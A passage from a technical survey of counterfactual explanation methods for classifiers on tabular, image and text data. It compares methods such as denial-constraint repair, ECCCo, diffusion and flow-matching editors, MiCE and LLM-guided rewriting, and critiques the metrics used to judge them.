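| Credit card default | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| Lending Club | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

On all five datasets, CounterFlowNet's alternatives were the closest to the original input and DiCE's were the least isolated. On the income data, raising the weight on plausibility reduced isolation but increased distance. Between 94% and 100% of CounterFlowNet's alternatives were valid. Furman and colleagues switched off the plausibility term in a separate comparison on four datasets, where they divided every numerical feature into four bands, so those results don't show whether the alternatives were supported by the data.

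A good average score can also hide strange combinations. For a 25-year-old unmarried salesman, CounterFlowNet produced two alternatives with a predicted high income. Both change his place in the household to "wife" but leave his sex as male.

### Rules that exclude combinations

An explicit rule called a denial constraint can exclude such a case by naming a combination of values that must not occur, either in one row of a table or across two. *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints* (Asael, Deutch and colleagues, 2026) uses New York property listings as an example. One rule is that no property in Manhattan has more than four bedrooms. Another is that if one property has more bedrooms and more bathrooms than another of the same type, it can't have a smaller floor area. A program finds rules about pairs of rows by searching the data for patterns without exceptions, and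 experts can add their own.

The method alternates between DiCE, which proposes alternatives, and a constraint solver, which moves each one to the nearest row that obeys every rule. If the move undoes the change in the prediction, the method starts again from the repaired row.

In one example, a model predicts that a Manhattan flat with one bedroom, one bathroom and 679 square feet is worth less than $1 million. DiCE enlarges it to 1,750 square feet, which breaks the second rule because flats with more rooms in the data have less space. The solver cuts the area to 704 square feet, and the prediction drops below $1 million again. A second round produces a valid alternative with three bathrooms and 1,568 square feet.

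Asael and colleagues tested four datasets, using ten rows from each in ten runs. Between 55.9% and 100% of DiCE's alternatives broke at least one rule. Every alternative from C-CHVAE on the income data also broke at least one, with 3.9 violations on average, although that comparison covered only ten people. Their own method's alternatives broke no rules. Their distances were less than 10% higher than DiCE's on two datasets, about 31% higher on a third, and at least 36% lower on the property data. The solver initially took more than five hours on the largest table, but caching and filtering the rules reduced this to between five and six minutes.

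The absence of violations follows from the design, so it isn't independent evidence of realism. On the census data, the mining program found 2,566 rules and the researchers enforced a random 200 of them. Mined rules can also be too strict. The limit of 704 square feet in the example comes from a single Brooklyn listing with three bedrooms and two bathrooms, yet it excludes every one-bedroom, one-bathroom flat of 750 square feet, even though such a flat could easily exist. An alternative can also obey every rule and still fall in a region without any training cases.

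*Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (Bobek, Bałec and Nalepa, 2026) uses softer rules. Its method, DANCE, learns a graph of how features depend on each other and penalises alternatives that depart from it. An expert's rule takes precedence if it conflicts with the learned graph. Across 140 datasets, adding the penalty raised plausibility by about 20%, as measured by the same penalty. The alternatives changed more features and were less diverse, since changing one feature often requires changing those that depend on it.

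They also tried DANCE on marketing emails, using rules from marketing experts. A model with 67% accuracy had classified 5,000 campaigns as poor. DANCE found a change that reversed the prediction for 3,248 of them (65%), most often a different sending hour, and found none for the rest. They counted changed predictions but didn't test whether more people opened the revised emails.

### Who pays for the restriction

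A search restricted to regions with data can't find a closer alternative than an exact unrestricted search, because it chooses from fewer inputs. Pawelczyk and colleagues measure the difficulty of a change by how many percentile points it moves the applicant. In their invented example, raising monthly income from $2,500 to $10,000 moves an applicant from the 40th to the 95th percentile, a shift of 55 points, while reducing card debt from $5,000 to $3,500 is a shift of only 20 points. In their experiments on real data, alternatives better supported by the data tended to require larger shifts.

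Sometimes the restricted region contains no alternative. Asael and colleagues tried replacing their solver with a search for the nearest real row that had the same fixed features. On datasets with fixed features, the search failed 10–20% of the time. When it succeeded, the alternatives it found were 63–197% further from the original input than the solver's. They add that showing one person another's record may violate the other person's privacy.

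These drawbacks affect some groups more than others. Suppose the bank has approved hundreds of 40-year-olds but only three people under 25, all with high incomes. A search that keeps age fixed would set a much higher target income for a 22-year-old than for a 40-year-old, even if the classifier ignored age. The difference would come from the bank's past lending, not its current model. *Simple Steps to Success* (2023) reports that C-CHVAE fails on some tasks where fixed and changeable features are strongly related, and warns that such relationships are often discriminatory.

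### Realism the model never learned

When a separate model keeps the alternative realistic, the result depends on both that model and the classifier that made the decision. In the example where debt is always half of income, the autoencoder prevents the search from lowering debt alone, so the applicant never learns that the classifier would have accepted the application with only that change.

Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, illustrate the problem with a network that recognises handwritten digits with over 90% accuracy. They searched for changes to an image of a 9 that would make the network classify it as a 7. Wachter's method returned an image that still looked like the original 9, while REVISE returned one that looked much more like a 7. The network classified both as 7s with high probability.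 The first image shows that the network can classify an image as a 7 even when it still looks like a 9. Someone who saw only the second would miss this and might conclude that the network had learned what a 7 looks like.

Altmeyer and colleagues call an alternative plausible if it fits the real distribution of the target class, and faithful if it fits what the explained model has learned about that class. (Pawelczyk and colleagues use "faithful" for closeness to the data, which is nearer to plausibility here.) Their method, ECCCo, tries to obtain realism from the explained model itself by minimising

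classification loss + λ₁ · distance + λ₂ · energy + λ₃ · uncertainty

The energy is the negative of the network's raw score for the target class, before conversion to probabilities. The uncertainty term comes from conformal prediction, which uses held-out cases to determine which classes are plausible for an input. This term grows when several classes are plausible.

To measure faithfulness, the researchers generate inputs with low energy by starting from random ones and repeatedly moving them towards lower energy, with some noise. They then average the distance from the alternative to these inputs. For plausibility, they average its distance to real cases of the target class. They compared groups of ordinary networks with groups of joint energy models, which learn to generate realistic inputs as well as classify them. On California housing data, where lower is better in every column, they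 found:

| Search | Unfaithfulness, ordinary networks | Implausibility, ordinary networks | Unfaithfulness, joint energy models | Implausibility, joint energy models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter's loss | 4.04 | 1.13 | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

REVISE's alternatives were equally plausible for both kinds of model, so one can tell almost nothing from their realism about which kind a bank is using. ECCCo's were much less plausible for the ordinary networks, as one would expect if those networks had learned little about realistic inputs. The same pattern appeared in a credit dataset. With REVISE, implausibility was 0.63 for both kinds of model, while with ECCCo it was 2.13 for the ordinary networks and 0.78 for the other kind.

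This is good evidence that a generator can hide a difference between models. The evidence that ECCCo describes ordinary networks correctly is weaker, because it improved faithfulness by only about 9% over Wachter's loss, on a measure that uses the same energy ECCCo minimises. Two networks can also agree on every prediction and have different energies. A classifier's probabilities depend only on the differences between its raw scores, so scores of 3 and 1 give the same probabilities as 8 and 6, but the energy of the first class changes from −3 to −8. Ordinary training doesn't determine which energies are right, but training a joint energy model does constrain them.

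ECCCo also needs gradients, and Altmeyer and colleagues found that it sometimes overshoots. A follow-up, *Counterfactual Training* (2026), uses counterfactuals during training so that the model's explanations become more plausible.

### When to restrict the search

An engineer looking for faults should leave the search unrestricted. An audit needs to find small pockets of inputs that the model approves and any reliance on race or sex, and a realism rule can exclude the inputs that would reveal them. An applicant contesting a decision also needs an unrestricted search if the question is how small a change would have altered the result. If the bank restricts the search, it can't call the alternative it finds the smallest change unless it states the restriction.

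The bank should restrict the search when it gives advice, because someone may spend years trying to reach the alternative, and when it presents an explanation as reflecting past repayments. For these purposes, a real case or an alternative close to several real cases is better evidence than a decoded one that only looks realistic. The bank should still test whichever it uses against recorded outcomes. If the search finds nothing, the bank can say that it found no supported alternative under its rules, but not that no change would have led to approval.

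Running both searches is often worth the extra time. For the loan applicant, the unrestricted search returns an income increase of 10,000, while the nearest approved borrower has 1,000 more income and 8,000 less debt. The first result shows that the model would accept higher income alone, and the second comes from a borrower with a repayment record.

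## Changing images

The searches used for loan applications can also be run on pictures, with each pixel as a feature, but the results are usually disappointing. Suppose a network recognises a handwritten 3, and we search for the smallest change that would make it classify the picture as an 8. The search tends to return a picture that still looks like a 3, with faint changes spread over many pixels, rather than one in which the open left side of the 3 has closed. This is an adversarial example, an input that looks unchanged to a person but that the model now misclassifies.

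Small changes are enough because an image has so many pixels. By the earlier rule for linear regions, if every pixel changes by the same amount, that amount needs to be the gap in the score divided by the sum of the slopes. Suppose the gap is 0.8, as for the loan applicant, and the score changes by 0.05 when any one of the picture's 784 pixels goes from black to white. The slopes add up to 39.2, so changing every pixel by 2% of the range is enough. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, and with the same slopes each would need to change by only about 0.01%.

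### Adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations

Attackers and explainers often solve the same problem. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared Wachter's method with DeepFool, an attack that moves an input x by

−f(x) / ‖w‖² · w

where f(x) is the score and w is the list of slopes. They proved that if the score is linear near x and Wachter's search lands exactly on the boundary, the two methods return the same point. For the loan applicant, DeepFool would return the straight-line alternative from the earlier table, with 3.9 more income and 4.9 less debt.

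Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that the two differ because an adversarial example must be misclassified and a counterfactual need not be. A classifier that never made a mistake would have no adversarial examples, but one could still explain why it called a picture a 3 by showing a similar picture of a 9. A smaller difference is how close each must be to the original. An attacker can use any misclassified picture that is close enough, but a counterfactual should avoid needless changes because they can mislead. If a counterfactual also changes an applicant's gender, she may think that gender mattered when it had no effect.

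Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent and differ only in the meaning of their features. People understand "8,000 less debt", but not a list of 784 brightness changes. Freiesleben's distinction, which depends on whether the model's answer is wrong, seems the better definition, but a search program can't use it because its formula contains no true label. Someone has to look at the result to see whether the answer is wrong.

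Freiesleben attributes the problem with images to poor coverage by the training data. MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 70,000 images, while 784 pixels with 256 levels of grey can form about 10^1888. Training images of different classes are also far apart, so the training data probably don't cover the nearest input with a different answer. Goodfellow and colleagues instead blamed adversarial examples on the near-linear behaviour of networks, as in the calculation above. Ilyas and colleagues found that some adversarial changes use patterns that predict the class in the training data but that people ignore. If so, an adversarial example can support a learning claim, even though it is useless as an explanation to most people.

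### Guided diffusion

Many recent methods keep the search among realistic pictures with a diffusion model, a generator trained to remove noise from images. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, describe the usual procedure:

1. The program mixes the original image with random noise: x_t = √a · x + √(1 − a) · noise. If a = 0.64, the result is 0.8 times the image plus 0.6 times the noise. This hides the details but preserves the general layout.
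2. The diffusion model estimates the noise in x_t. If the program only removed this estimate, a little at a time, it would end up with a realistic picture similar to the original.
3. To steer the picture towards the target answer, the program subtracts √(1 − a) · ∇ log p(target | x_t) from the estimate. The gradient ∇ shows how each pixel would have to change to make the target answer more probable.
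4. The program holds the rest of the picture close to the original, either with a penalty on distance or with a mask that allows changes only in certain regions.
5. It removes some of the noise and repeats steps 2 to 4 until the picture is clean. The explained classifier then has to confirm that its answer has changed.

Step 3 has its own coverage problem because most classifiers were not trained on noisy images. The DiME method therefore generates a clean version of the picture at every step and gives that to the classifier. This takes around 1,800 denoising steps per alternative. FastDiME estimates the clean picture in one step and is about 20 times faster, but *FiRe* (2026) warns that errors in this estimate can make the gradients unstable. The region that matters to the classifier can also shift as the picture changes, so *MaskDiME* (2026) updates its mask using the classifier's gradients.

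A diffusion model makes adversarial examples less likely but doesn't rule them out. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, point out that a classifier's predictions can also vary erratically among realistic images, so the smallest realistic change may exploit a quirk that reveals little about the classifier's general behaviour. Their method trains a smoother copy of the classifier and follows the copy's gradients until the original classifier's prediction changes. Pawelczyk and colleagues' proof also supports this concern, since it shows that C-CHVAE solves the same problem as an attack called NAE when the two use the same generator and C-CHVAE has no fixed features.

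### Flow matching

Flow matching can replace the detour through noise with a learned path from one image to another. Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues (2026), in *CounterFlow*, train a network to follow such paths:

1. The program picks two classes, such as frog and ship, and draws training images that the explained classifier assigns to each.
2. It pairs each frog with the most similar ship in the batch, comparing them in an autoencoder's latent space.
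3. It picks a point on the straight line between the two images, x_t = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · x₁, with t between 0 and 1. The network learns to predict the direction of travel, x₁ − x₀, from this point, the value of t and the two classes.
4. A second penalty applies if the classifier doesn't answer "ship" slightly further along. It counts for more near the end of the path.

To explain a new image, the program starts from that image and takes 40 small steps in the predicted direction. If the network predicts at every step that a pixel should brighten by 0.6, each step adds 0.015.

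On CIFAR-10, every alternative image changed the classifier's answer, and on handwritten digits 99.6% did. Sevellec and colleagues measured realism with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the features a network extracts from two sets of images and is lower when the sets are more alike. The FID between the CIFAR-10 alternatives and real images of the target class was 62.5, compared with 115.0 for an older method, C3LT. FastDiME needed about 900 times as much computation and changed the classifier's answer in only 16% of cases. All the images were at most 32 by 32 pixels, so these results may not carry over to photographs of ordinary size.

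Both penalties were necessary. Without the second, only 68.9% of the alternatives were valid. With the second alone, only 48.9% were valid, and the pictures no longer looked like real images.

Sevellec and colleagues also swapped the classifier:

| Explained classifier | Accuracy | Valid alternatives | FID to target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 94.8% | 100% | 62.5 |
| Same network without its usual input scaling | 86.3% | 100% | 64.0 |
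| Network trained to resist adversarial examples | 87.5% | 83.5% | 55.7 |

The second classifier makes more than twice as many mistakes as the first, yet its alternatives are about equally realistic. A convincing picture of a ship is therefore poor evidence that the classifier has learned what ships look like. The third classifier was harder to explain, probably because small changes no longer make it misclassify an image, so an alternative has to look more like the target class to be classified as that class.

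In most of the paths that Sevellec and colleagues show, the classifier's answer switched early, and the remaining steps only made the new object more believable. The first and last pictures therefore differ in many ways that weren't needed to switch the answer. Showing the picture at the point of the switch would help readers separate the changes made before it from those made after.

### Editing named concepts

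Another way to make changes easier to interpret is to edit a concept with a name, such as a smile. Oueslati and colleagues built a diffusion model, C-VCE, that estimates a list of concepts from the noisy image and uses the list to remove the noise. A user changes "smiling" from 0 to 1, and the program combines two noise estimates:

(1 + w) · estimate with the edited list − w · estimate with the original list

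With w = 3, this is four times the first minus three times the second, which exaggerates the effect of the edit. A mask pulls the picture back towards the original wherever a classifier's gradient for the concept is weak.

They tested C-VCE on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labelled attributes, and compared it with L-DVCE, which is guided by a classifier. When adding smiles, C-VCE changed a separate classifier's answer in 97.9% of cases, slightly fewer than L-DVCE's 99.8%. But C-VCE's average pixel change was 31% smaller, and a face detector failed to find a face in 2.4% of its pictures, compared with 3.8% for L-DVCE.

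A program can look for concepts in a large pretrained vision model without a list of labelled ones. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, represent an image as a list of numbers and move it along one learned direction at a time, stopping at the edge of the range found in the data. A generator then turns the result into an image. In a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars, they found that changing the rail tracks could flip the prediction. Retraining the classifier with these images raised its average accuracy across groups of images with and without tracks from 96.4% to 97.2%.

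The names of such concepts can mislead. One direction was automatically labeled "bin", but the edited pictures showed that it changed the body of the railway car. The "tracks" direction responded to a central view down a receding track, not to rails wherever they appeared in the picture.

### A brain scan classified as healthy

In medicine, a realistic counterfactual image can look like a forecast of disease. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, avoid generators because a generator's tendencies are hard to separate from the classifier's. They start from a scan classified as healthy and find the most similar scan classified as a tumour. They have already identified a small set of pixels in the second scan that is enough for the classifier to output "tumour". The program moves the brightness of a small patch of the healthy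 scan step by step towards the values of those pixels, and tries larger patches if the classification doesn't change.

The test used 560 brain scans and 277 pictures of skin lesions that the classifiers had labelled negative, correctly or not. Within a fairly strict limit on visual difference, the method changed the classifier's answer for 85% of the brain scans, more than either a diffusion model or an older type of generator did. Within a looser limit, it changed the answer for 67% of the skin lesions. The two generators succeeded more often when larger changes were allowed, but some of the diffusion model's pictures showed a completely different sample from the original.

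The classifier missed a tumour in one of the brain scans. A clinician can conclude from the altered scan that the classifier would have answered "tumour" if a particular patch had been slightly different. She can also choose the patch herself and test whether changing it is enough to flip the answer. If a change that looks nothing like disease flips it, she has reason to distrust the classifier.

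A clinician can't conclude that a tumour would look like the altered patch, because the method isn't meant to simulate disease and the patch may be unlike anything in the training scans. She also can't conclude from a negative answer on the original scan that the patient is healthy. A failed search doesn't show that a region is irrelevant, since the program tries only certain patch shapes and brightness values. Kelly and colleagues have not yet tested whether clinicians find the pictures useful.

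A clinician who wants to know how diseased scans differ from healthy ones needs another method. *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) presents one that learns which features are specific to each group and swaps them without using a classifier. The resulting images describe the two groups of patients, so they can't explain why a particular classifier gave its answer.

### What the generator cannot draw

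A generator learns from its own training images, so it has gaps in coverage too. Oueslati and colleagues tried to add beards to photographs of women, a combination that is rare in CelebA. L-DVCE changed the classifier's prediction in 74.8% of cases and C-VCE in only 1.3%. C-VCE had learned that women seldom have beards, so it left most of the faces without one.

Oueslati and colleagues count this as a strength, because L-DVCE's beards looked pasted on. That is reasonable if the aim is a realistic picture. An auditor, though, could conclude from the 1.3% that the classifier almost never detects a beard on a woman, when the generator had failed to draw one. L-DVCE's odd pictures prove that the classifier can label a woman as bearded, but they are weak evidence about how it would treat real photographs of bearded women.

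A generator can also change features that merely correlate with the target class. People with blond hair in CelebA are often female and wearing heavy make-up, and some methods change all three features at once. If the classifier's prediction then changes, the picture alone isn't enough to tell whether hair, make-up or something else was responsible.

To check for these problems, an engineer can count how many of the generator's training images contain the requested combination. She can also add noise to real photographs of the combination and let the generator restore them without guidance. If the combination disappears, the generator can't draw it reliably. She can also try a second counterfactual method. If it changes the classifier's answer where the first method failed, the classifier didn't cause the failure. When features change together, she can edit each one separately and run the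 classifier on every version.

Some faults are visible only across many images. Kelly and colleagues measured the distances between all pairs of images before and after alteration. The older generator's altered scans could each pass a validity test, but they were much more alike than the originals, which suggests that the generator had learned to turn every scan into nearly the same image.

The generator also needs a test that doesn't depend on how good the explanations look. *GRAIL* (2026), which explains predictions about time series, checks whether held-out observations fall within the generator's predicted ranges as often as they should. Its generator was badly calibrated on the same data where its explanations scored best for faithfulness.

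### How people edit misclassified images

In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) asked whether machine-generated counterfactual images resemble the ones people would make. They showed 42 computer science students 50 handwritten digits that a network had misclassified. Each student saw the right and wrong labels and edited the picture to help the network label it correctly. The researchers told half of the students to make the smallest possible changes. Five other people edited 30 misclassified doodles of objects such as helicopters and pizzas.

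The researchers ran four methods on the same images, including Wachter's and REVISE. On the digits, people made larger changes than every method except REVISE, even when asked to make the smallest change. Under Monte Carlo dropout, the network gave the target answer an average probability of 0.94 for the human versions, compared with 0.33 to 0.66 for the methods' versions. When the network misclassified a helicopter as a mushroom, people added rotor blades, while the methods that returned a picture made changes too faint to notice.

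Delaney and colleagues conclude that people prefer alternatives close to a typical member of the target class. The task may have encouraged this, since the easiest way to help a program recognise a 5 is to draw a clearer 5. The students also couldn't see how the network responded to their edits, so their drawings show what people think a 5 should look like rather than which features the network uses. A method that imitated them would produce clearer pictures but could hide the faint changes that fool the network.

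The earlier studies that Delaney and colleagues review gave weak evidence that such pictures help people understand a classifier. In one, 26 people learned to identify birds. Those who saw counterfactual regions highlighted were right 77.8% of the time, against 71.1% for those with no explanation, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. In another, 1,150 people drew doodles of assigned objects for a classifier to name. When the classifier got a doodle wrong, seeing other drawings of the same object improved people's understanding of the system, but seeing drawings of other objects did not.

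## Rewriting text

A program can't change a word by 1% the way it can brighten a pixel by 1%. Suppose a classifier labels this review negative: "A dull film with one good scene. 3/10." The network represents each word as a list of numbers. Gradient descent could shift those numbers slightly, but the new list would usually match no word, so the program has to swap whole words instead. With a vocabulary of 30,000, there are 240,000 ways to replace one of the review's eight words and about 25 billion ways to replace two. Most of the results break the grammar or the meaning, as in "A dull film with one good although."

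Researchers also have no agreed measure of distance between texts. Many use the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Some count words and others count characters. Replacing "dull" with "slow" and replacing it with "brilliant" are both one-word edits, although only the second reverses the opinion. Others use embedding similarity. A network turns each text into a vector e, and the similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

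similarity(x, x') = e(x) · e(x') / (‖e(x)‖ · ‖e(x')‖)

The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine similarity of 24/25 = 0.96. The similarity between two texts depends on which network computes their vectors. Two reviews of the same film can score high even if one praises it and the other doesn't.

Some early programs were adversarial attacks, such as HotFlip (2018), which uses the classifier's gradients to estimate the effect of each possible substitution and keeps the most effective ones, whether or not they make sense. CLOSS (2021) first uses BERT to list words that fit the context, then chooses among them.

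### MiCE and Polyjuice

Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, use a second model to write the replacement words. The first of the method's two stages trains this editor, which is based on T5, a language model that fills gaps in text. For each training review, the program ranks the words by the size of the classifier's gradient, masks the top 20% to 55%, and puts the review's label in front. The editor learns to restore the missing words, and so learns which words go with which label.

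The second stage explains a new prediction:

1. The program masks the highest-ranked words in the review and puts the target label in front.
2. The editor fills the gaps in 15 different ways, and the classifier labels each result.
3. A binary search adjusts the masked share between 0% and 55%. It tries a smaller share after a success and a larger one after a failure.
4. If no edit gives the target answer, the three most promising go into another round, up to three rounds in all.

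Masking 28% of the review above would hide about two words, perhaps "dull" and "3/10". The editor might return "A charming film with one good scene. 8/10." If the classifier labels that positive, the program tries masking only the top word. If the top word is "3/10", and the classifier also labels "A dull film with one good scene. 8/10." positive, the explanation changes only the rating.

Ross and colleagues found a real case of this kind. Their classifier labelled a warm review positive, and MiCE flipped the label to negative by changing "7/10" to "4/10", leaving all the praise in place. They then examined 902 reviews whose labels MiCE had flipped by changing at most 5% of the words. Ratings such as "10/10" and "4/10" were among the words it removed most often relative to their frequency in the data. This is good evidence that the classifier relied heavily on ratings, which a reader of the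 reviews might not have guessed.

MiCE reached the target answer for all 5,000 film reviews in its main test and changed between 17% and 19% of the words on average. It was less effective on multiple-choice reading questions, where it succeeded in 91.5% to 94.5% of cases and changed a third of the words. Omitting the label in front of the text from either stage roughly doubled the size of the edits to film reviews.

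The edits aren't strictly minimal, because the program doesn't check whether part of an edit would have been enough. Each edit took about 15 seconds, and every round after the first needs 180 candidate texts. The larger practical drawback is that someone has to retrain the editor for each new task.

*Polyjuice*, by contrast, generates rewrites without using the classifier being explained. Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) built it by training GPT-2, an early text generator, on 186,451 pairs of similar sentences. Each pair has a control code for the main difference between its sentences, such as negation, a change of quantity, or an insertion. A user supplies a sentence and can also choose a code and mark where the change should go. A filter discards any result to which GPT-2 assigns a much lower probability than the original.

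The code fixes the type of edit but not the label. "Negation" could turn the example review into "Not a dull film" or "A dull film without one good scene", and only the first edit is likely to make the label positive. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out that the explained classifier is used only afterwards, to select the sentences with the largest effect on its prediction. *TIGTEC* (2023) adds that training such a generator requires ready-made pairs, which don't exist for every task.

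Separating the generator from the classifier is useful because edits that don't change the classifier's answer can also be informative. In Wu and colleagues' example, a classifier labels "It is great for kids" positive, but gives the same label to "It is scary for kids" and "It is great for no one". This suggests a fault that a search for changed labels would miss.

### Prompting a language model

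Current methods mostly replace the trained editor with a general-purpose language model and a written instruction. The language model explains another model's answer. *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues, 2024) introduced FIZLE, which needs no examples. Its "naive" prompt includes the task, the text, the classifier's predicted label, and an instruction to make minimal changes that would turn this label into the target. In the "guided" version, the language model first lists the words that caused the prediction, then edits as few of them as possible.

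The language model has no access to the classifier, so its list is a guess based on what the text means. For the example review, it would probably list "dull" and produce "A brilliant film with one good scene. 3/10." This edit fails if the classifier relies on the rating.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues reported the flip rate, the share of edits that change the classifier's answer. On IMDb, a set of long film reviews, GPT-4 with the naive prompt flipped 99.6% of the answers with an embedding similarity of 0.87. News articles were harder. On AG News, where a classifier sorts articles into world, sports, business or science and technology, GPT-4o with the naive prompt flipped 90.1%, but the similarity was only 0.41. The guided prompt kept the similarity at 0.74 but flipped only 62.5%. The test covered only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly, as stated in the prompt, so it gives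 no evidence about explaining the classifier's mistakes, which people may most need explained.

Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer (2025), in *Guiding LLMs to Generate High-Fidelity and High-Quality Counterfactual Explanations for Text Classification*, tested two ways of using the classifier when an LLM generates counterfactuals. Classifier-Guided Generation (CGG) puts the 25% of words with the largest gradients into the prompt, together with one worked example. Classifier-Guided Validation (CGV) collects five or ten edits generated without these hints, runs the classifier on all of them, and keeps the one closest to the original among those that change its prediction.

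Testing helped far more than the hints. With Llama 3.1, a small open model, a plain prompt flipped the answer for 93% of the film reviews, CGG for 94% and CGV for 99%. For the sentence pairs in SNLI, the figures were 45%, 40% and 84%. CGV also made smaller edits than the plain prompt, and its flip rates nearly matched those of MiCE, which needs a specially trained editor. The language models changed 70% to 75% of the words listed in the hints, but they often deleted a word or put in a near-synonym, such as "stands" for "standing", which left the answer unchanged.

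### Revising until the answer changes

If one attempt fails, the program can return it to the language model for revision. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, built a loop called iFlip:

1. The language model writes an edit from the original text, the predicted label and the target label.
2. The program runs the explained classifier on the edit. If the answer is the target, it returns the edit and stops.
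3. Otherwise, it gives the language model the failed edit with some feedback, requests a new one, and goes back to step 2. It allows up to five revisions.

The feedback can be the classifier's confidence, a list of the words that mattered most to its prediction, or a critique written by the language model. A combined version uses all three. In the film example, "A brilliant film with one good scene. 3/10." fails at step 2. If the word list contains "3/10", the next attempt may be "A brilliant film with one good scene. 8/10." The classifier labels this review "positive" and the loop stops, although changing the rating alone would have been enough. Stopping at the first success does not produce the smallest edit, but Wang and colleagues found that continuing lowered the flip rate because later revisions sometimes undid an edit that had worked.

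They compared iFlip with FIZLE, CGG and Causal What-Ifs, a method in which the language model revises its edits without outside feedback. These results are for Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters and BERT classifiers. For SNLI, the language model edited the second sentence of each pair:

| Method | IMDb: flipped | IMDb: similarity | AG News: flipped | AG News: similarity | SNLI: flipped | SNLI: similarity |
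|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIZLE (naive) | 92.4% | 0.87 | 41.6% | 0.71 | 53.4% | 0.93 |
| CGG | 88.7% | 0.87 | 52.6% | 0.69 | 27.1% | 0.94 |
| Causal What-Ifs | 92.2% | 0.79 | 63.6% | 0.46 | 42.0% | 0.90 |
| iFlip, written critique | 99.6% | 0.90 | 90.0% | 0.53 | 68.0% | 0.86 |
| iFlip, combined feedback | 100% | 0.90 | 97.5% | 0.46 | 60.2% | 0.93 |

Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 78.8% in flip rate, with a 4.95% loss of similarity. The loss was much larger on AG News, where the combined version more than doubled FIZLE's flip rate but lowered similarity by about a third. With another language model, Qwen3-32B, the flip rate rose from 16.4% to 97.5% and similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.47. This is probably because moving an article from sports to business means changing its subject. The edited text is then close to a different article, and a reader can't tell which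 of the many changes flipped the prediction.

Much of iFlip's success also seems to come from having several attempts and a classifier to check them, rather than from feedback about how the classifier works. With the smallest language model, OLMo 2, the loop flipped 74.2% of the AG News articles without feedback, compared with 30.8% for FIZLE. Adding a list of the most important words raised this to 80.2%, but a list of random words did almost as well, at 79.4%. When the language model edited the first sentence in SNLI, random words did better than the important ones (67.2% compared with 58.7%).

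Wang and colleagues also ran a user study with only three participants and ten AG News examples. On a six-point scale, the participants gave iFlip's edits an average of 5.1 for overall satisfaction, compared with 2.9 for FIZLE's and 2.7 for CGG's. Their ratings agreed well, but such a small sample can't show that most readers would prefer iFlip. The participants also didn't have to predict what the classifier would do next, so the study doesn't show whether the edits helped them understand it better.

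### How the measures mislead

A high flip rate may come from edits that have little to do with the original text. On the IMDb reviews, Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured a flip rate of 96.9% for Polyjuice, but a similarity of only 0.25. Replacing a negative review with an unrelated cheerful sentence would count as a success. The usual formula also counts any change in the classifier's answer, so an edit meant to turn a sports article into a business one counts as a flip even if the classifier answers "world" instead of "business".

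A low flip rate can be due more to the classifier than to the edits. Wang and colleagues tested the edits made for BERT on RoBERTa. FIZLE's edits to the second sentence in SNLI changed 53% of BERT's answers but 82% of RoBERTa's. One possible reason is that many of the edits did alter the logical relation, but BERT failed to detect the change.

Edits that do nothing get the highest embedding similarity, since an unchanged text scores 1. Wang and colleagues' averages include failed edits, so part of FIZLE's 0.86 on AG News with Qwen3-32B comes from articles that the language model barely changed. High similarity also doesn't rule out adversarial examples. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' test, BAE, an attack that uses BERT to swap words, flipped 79.6% of the IMDb answers with a similarity of 0.99.

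The third common measure is perplexity, which expresses how unlikely a language model finds a text of n tokens (words or parts of words):

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log p(token | earlier tokens))

If GPT-2 gives four tokens the probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.1, the perplexity is 10. If the last probability is 0.001 instead, the perplexity rises to about 32. Researchers take low perplexity as a sign of natural text.

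McAleese and Keane (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, compared five methods on 1,000 sentences from film reviews. Similarity here is based on the number of edits, and the perplexities are medians:

| Method | Flipped | Similarity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 63% | 0.86 | 653 |
| CLOSS | 96% | 0.75 | 489 |
| Polyjuice | 35% | 0.53 | 139 |
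| FIZLE (naive) | 88% | 0.70 | 277 |
| FIZLE (guided) | 85% | 0.72 | 312 |

Polyjuice has by far the best perplexity and the worst results on everything else. McAleese and Keane attribute this to its freedom to rewrite. A generator can lower perplexity by replacing an unusual sentence with a common one, which makes the text smoother but explains less. A real review full of slang and misspellings can have a high perplexity even if the classifier was trained on thousands like it.

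### Fluent text can lack coverage

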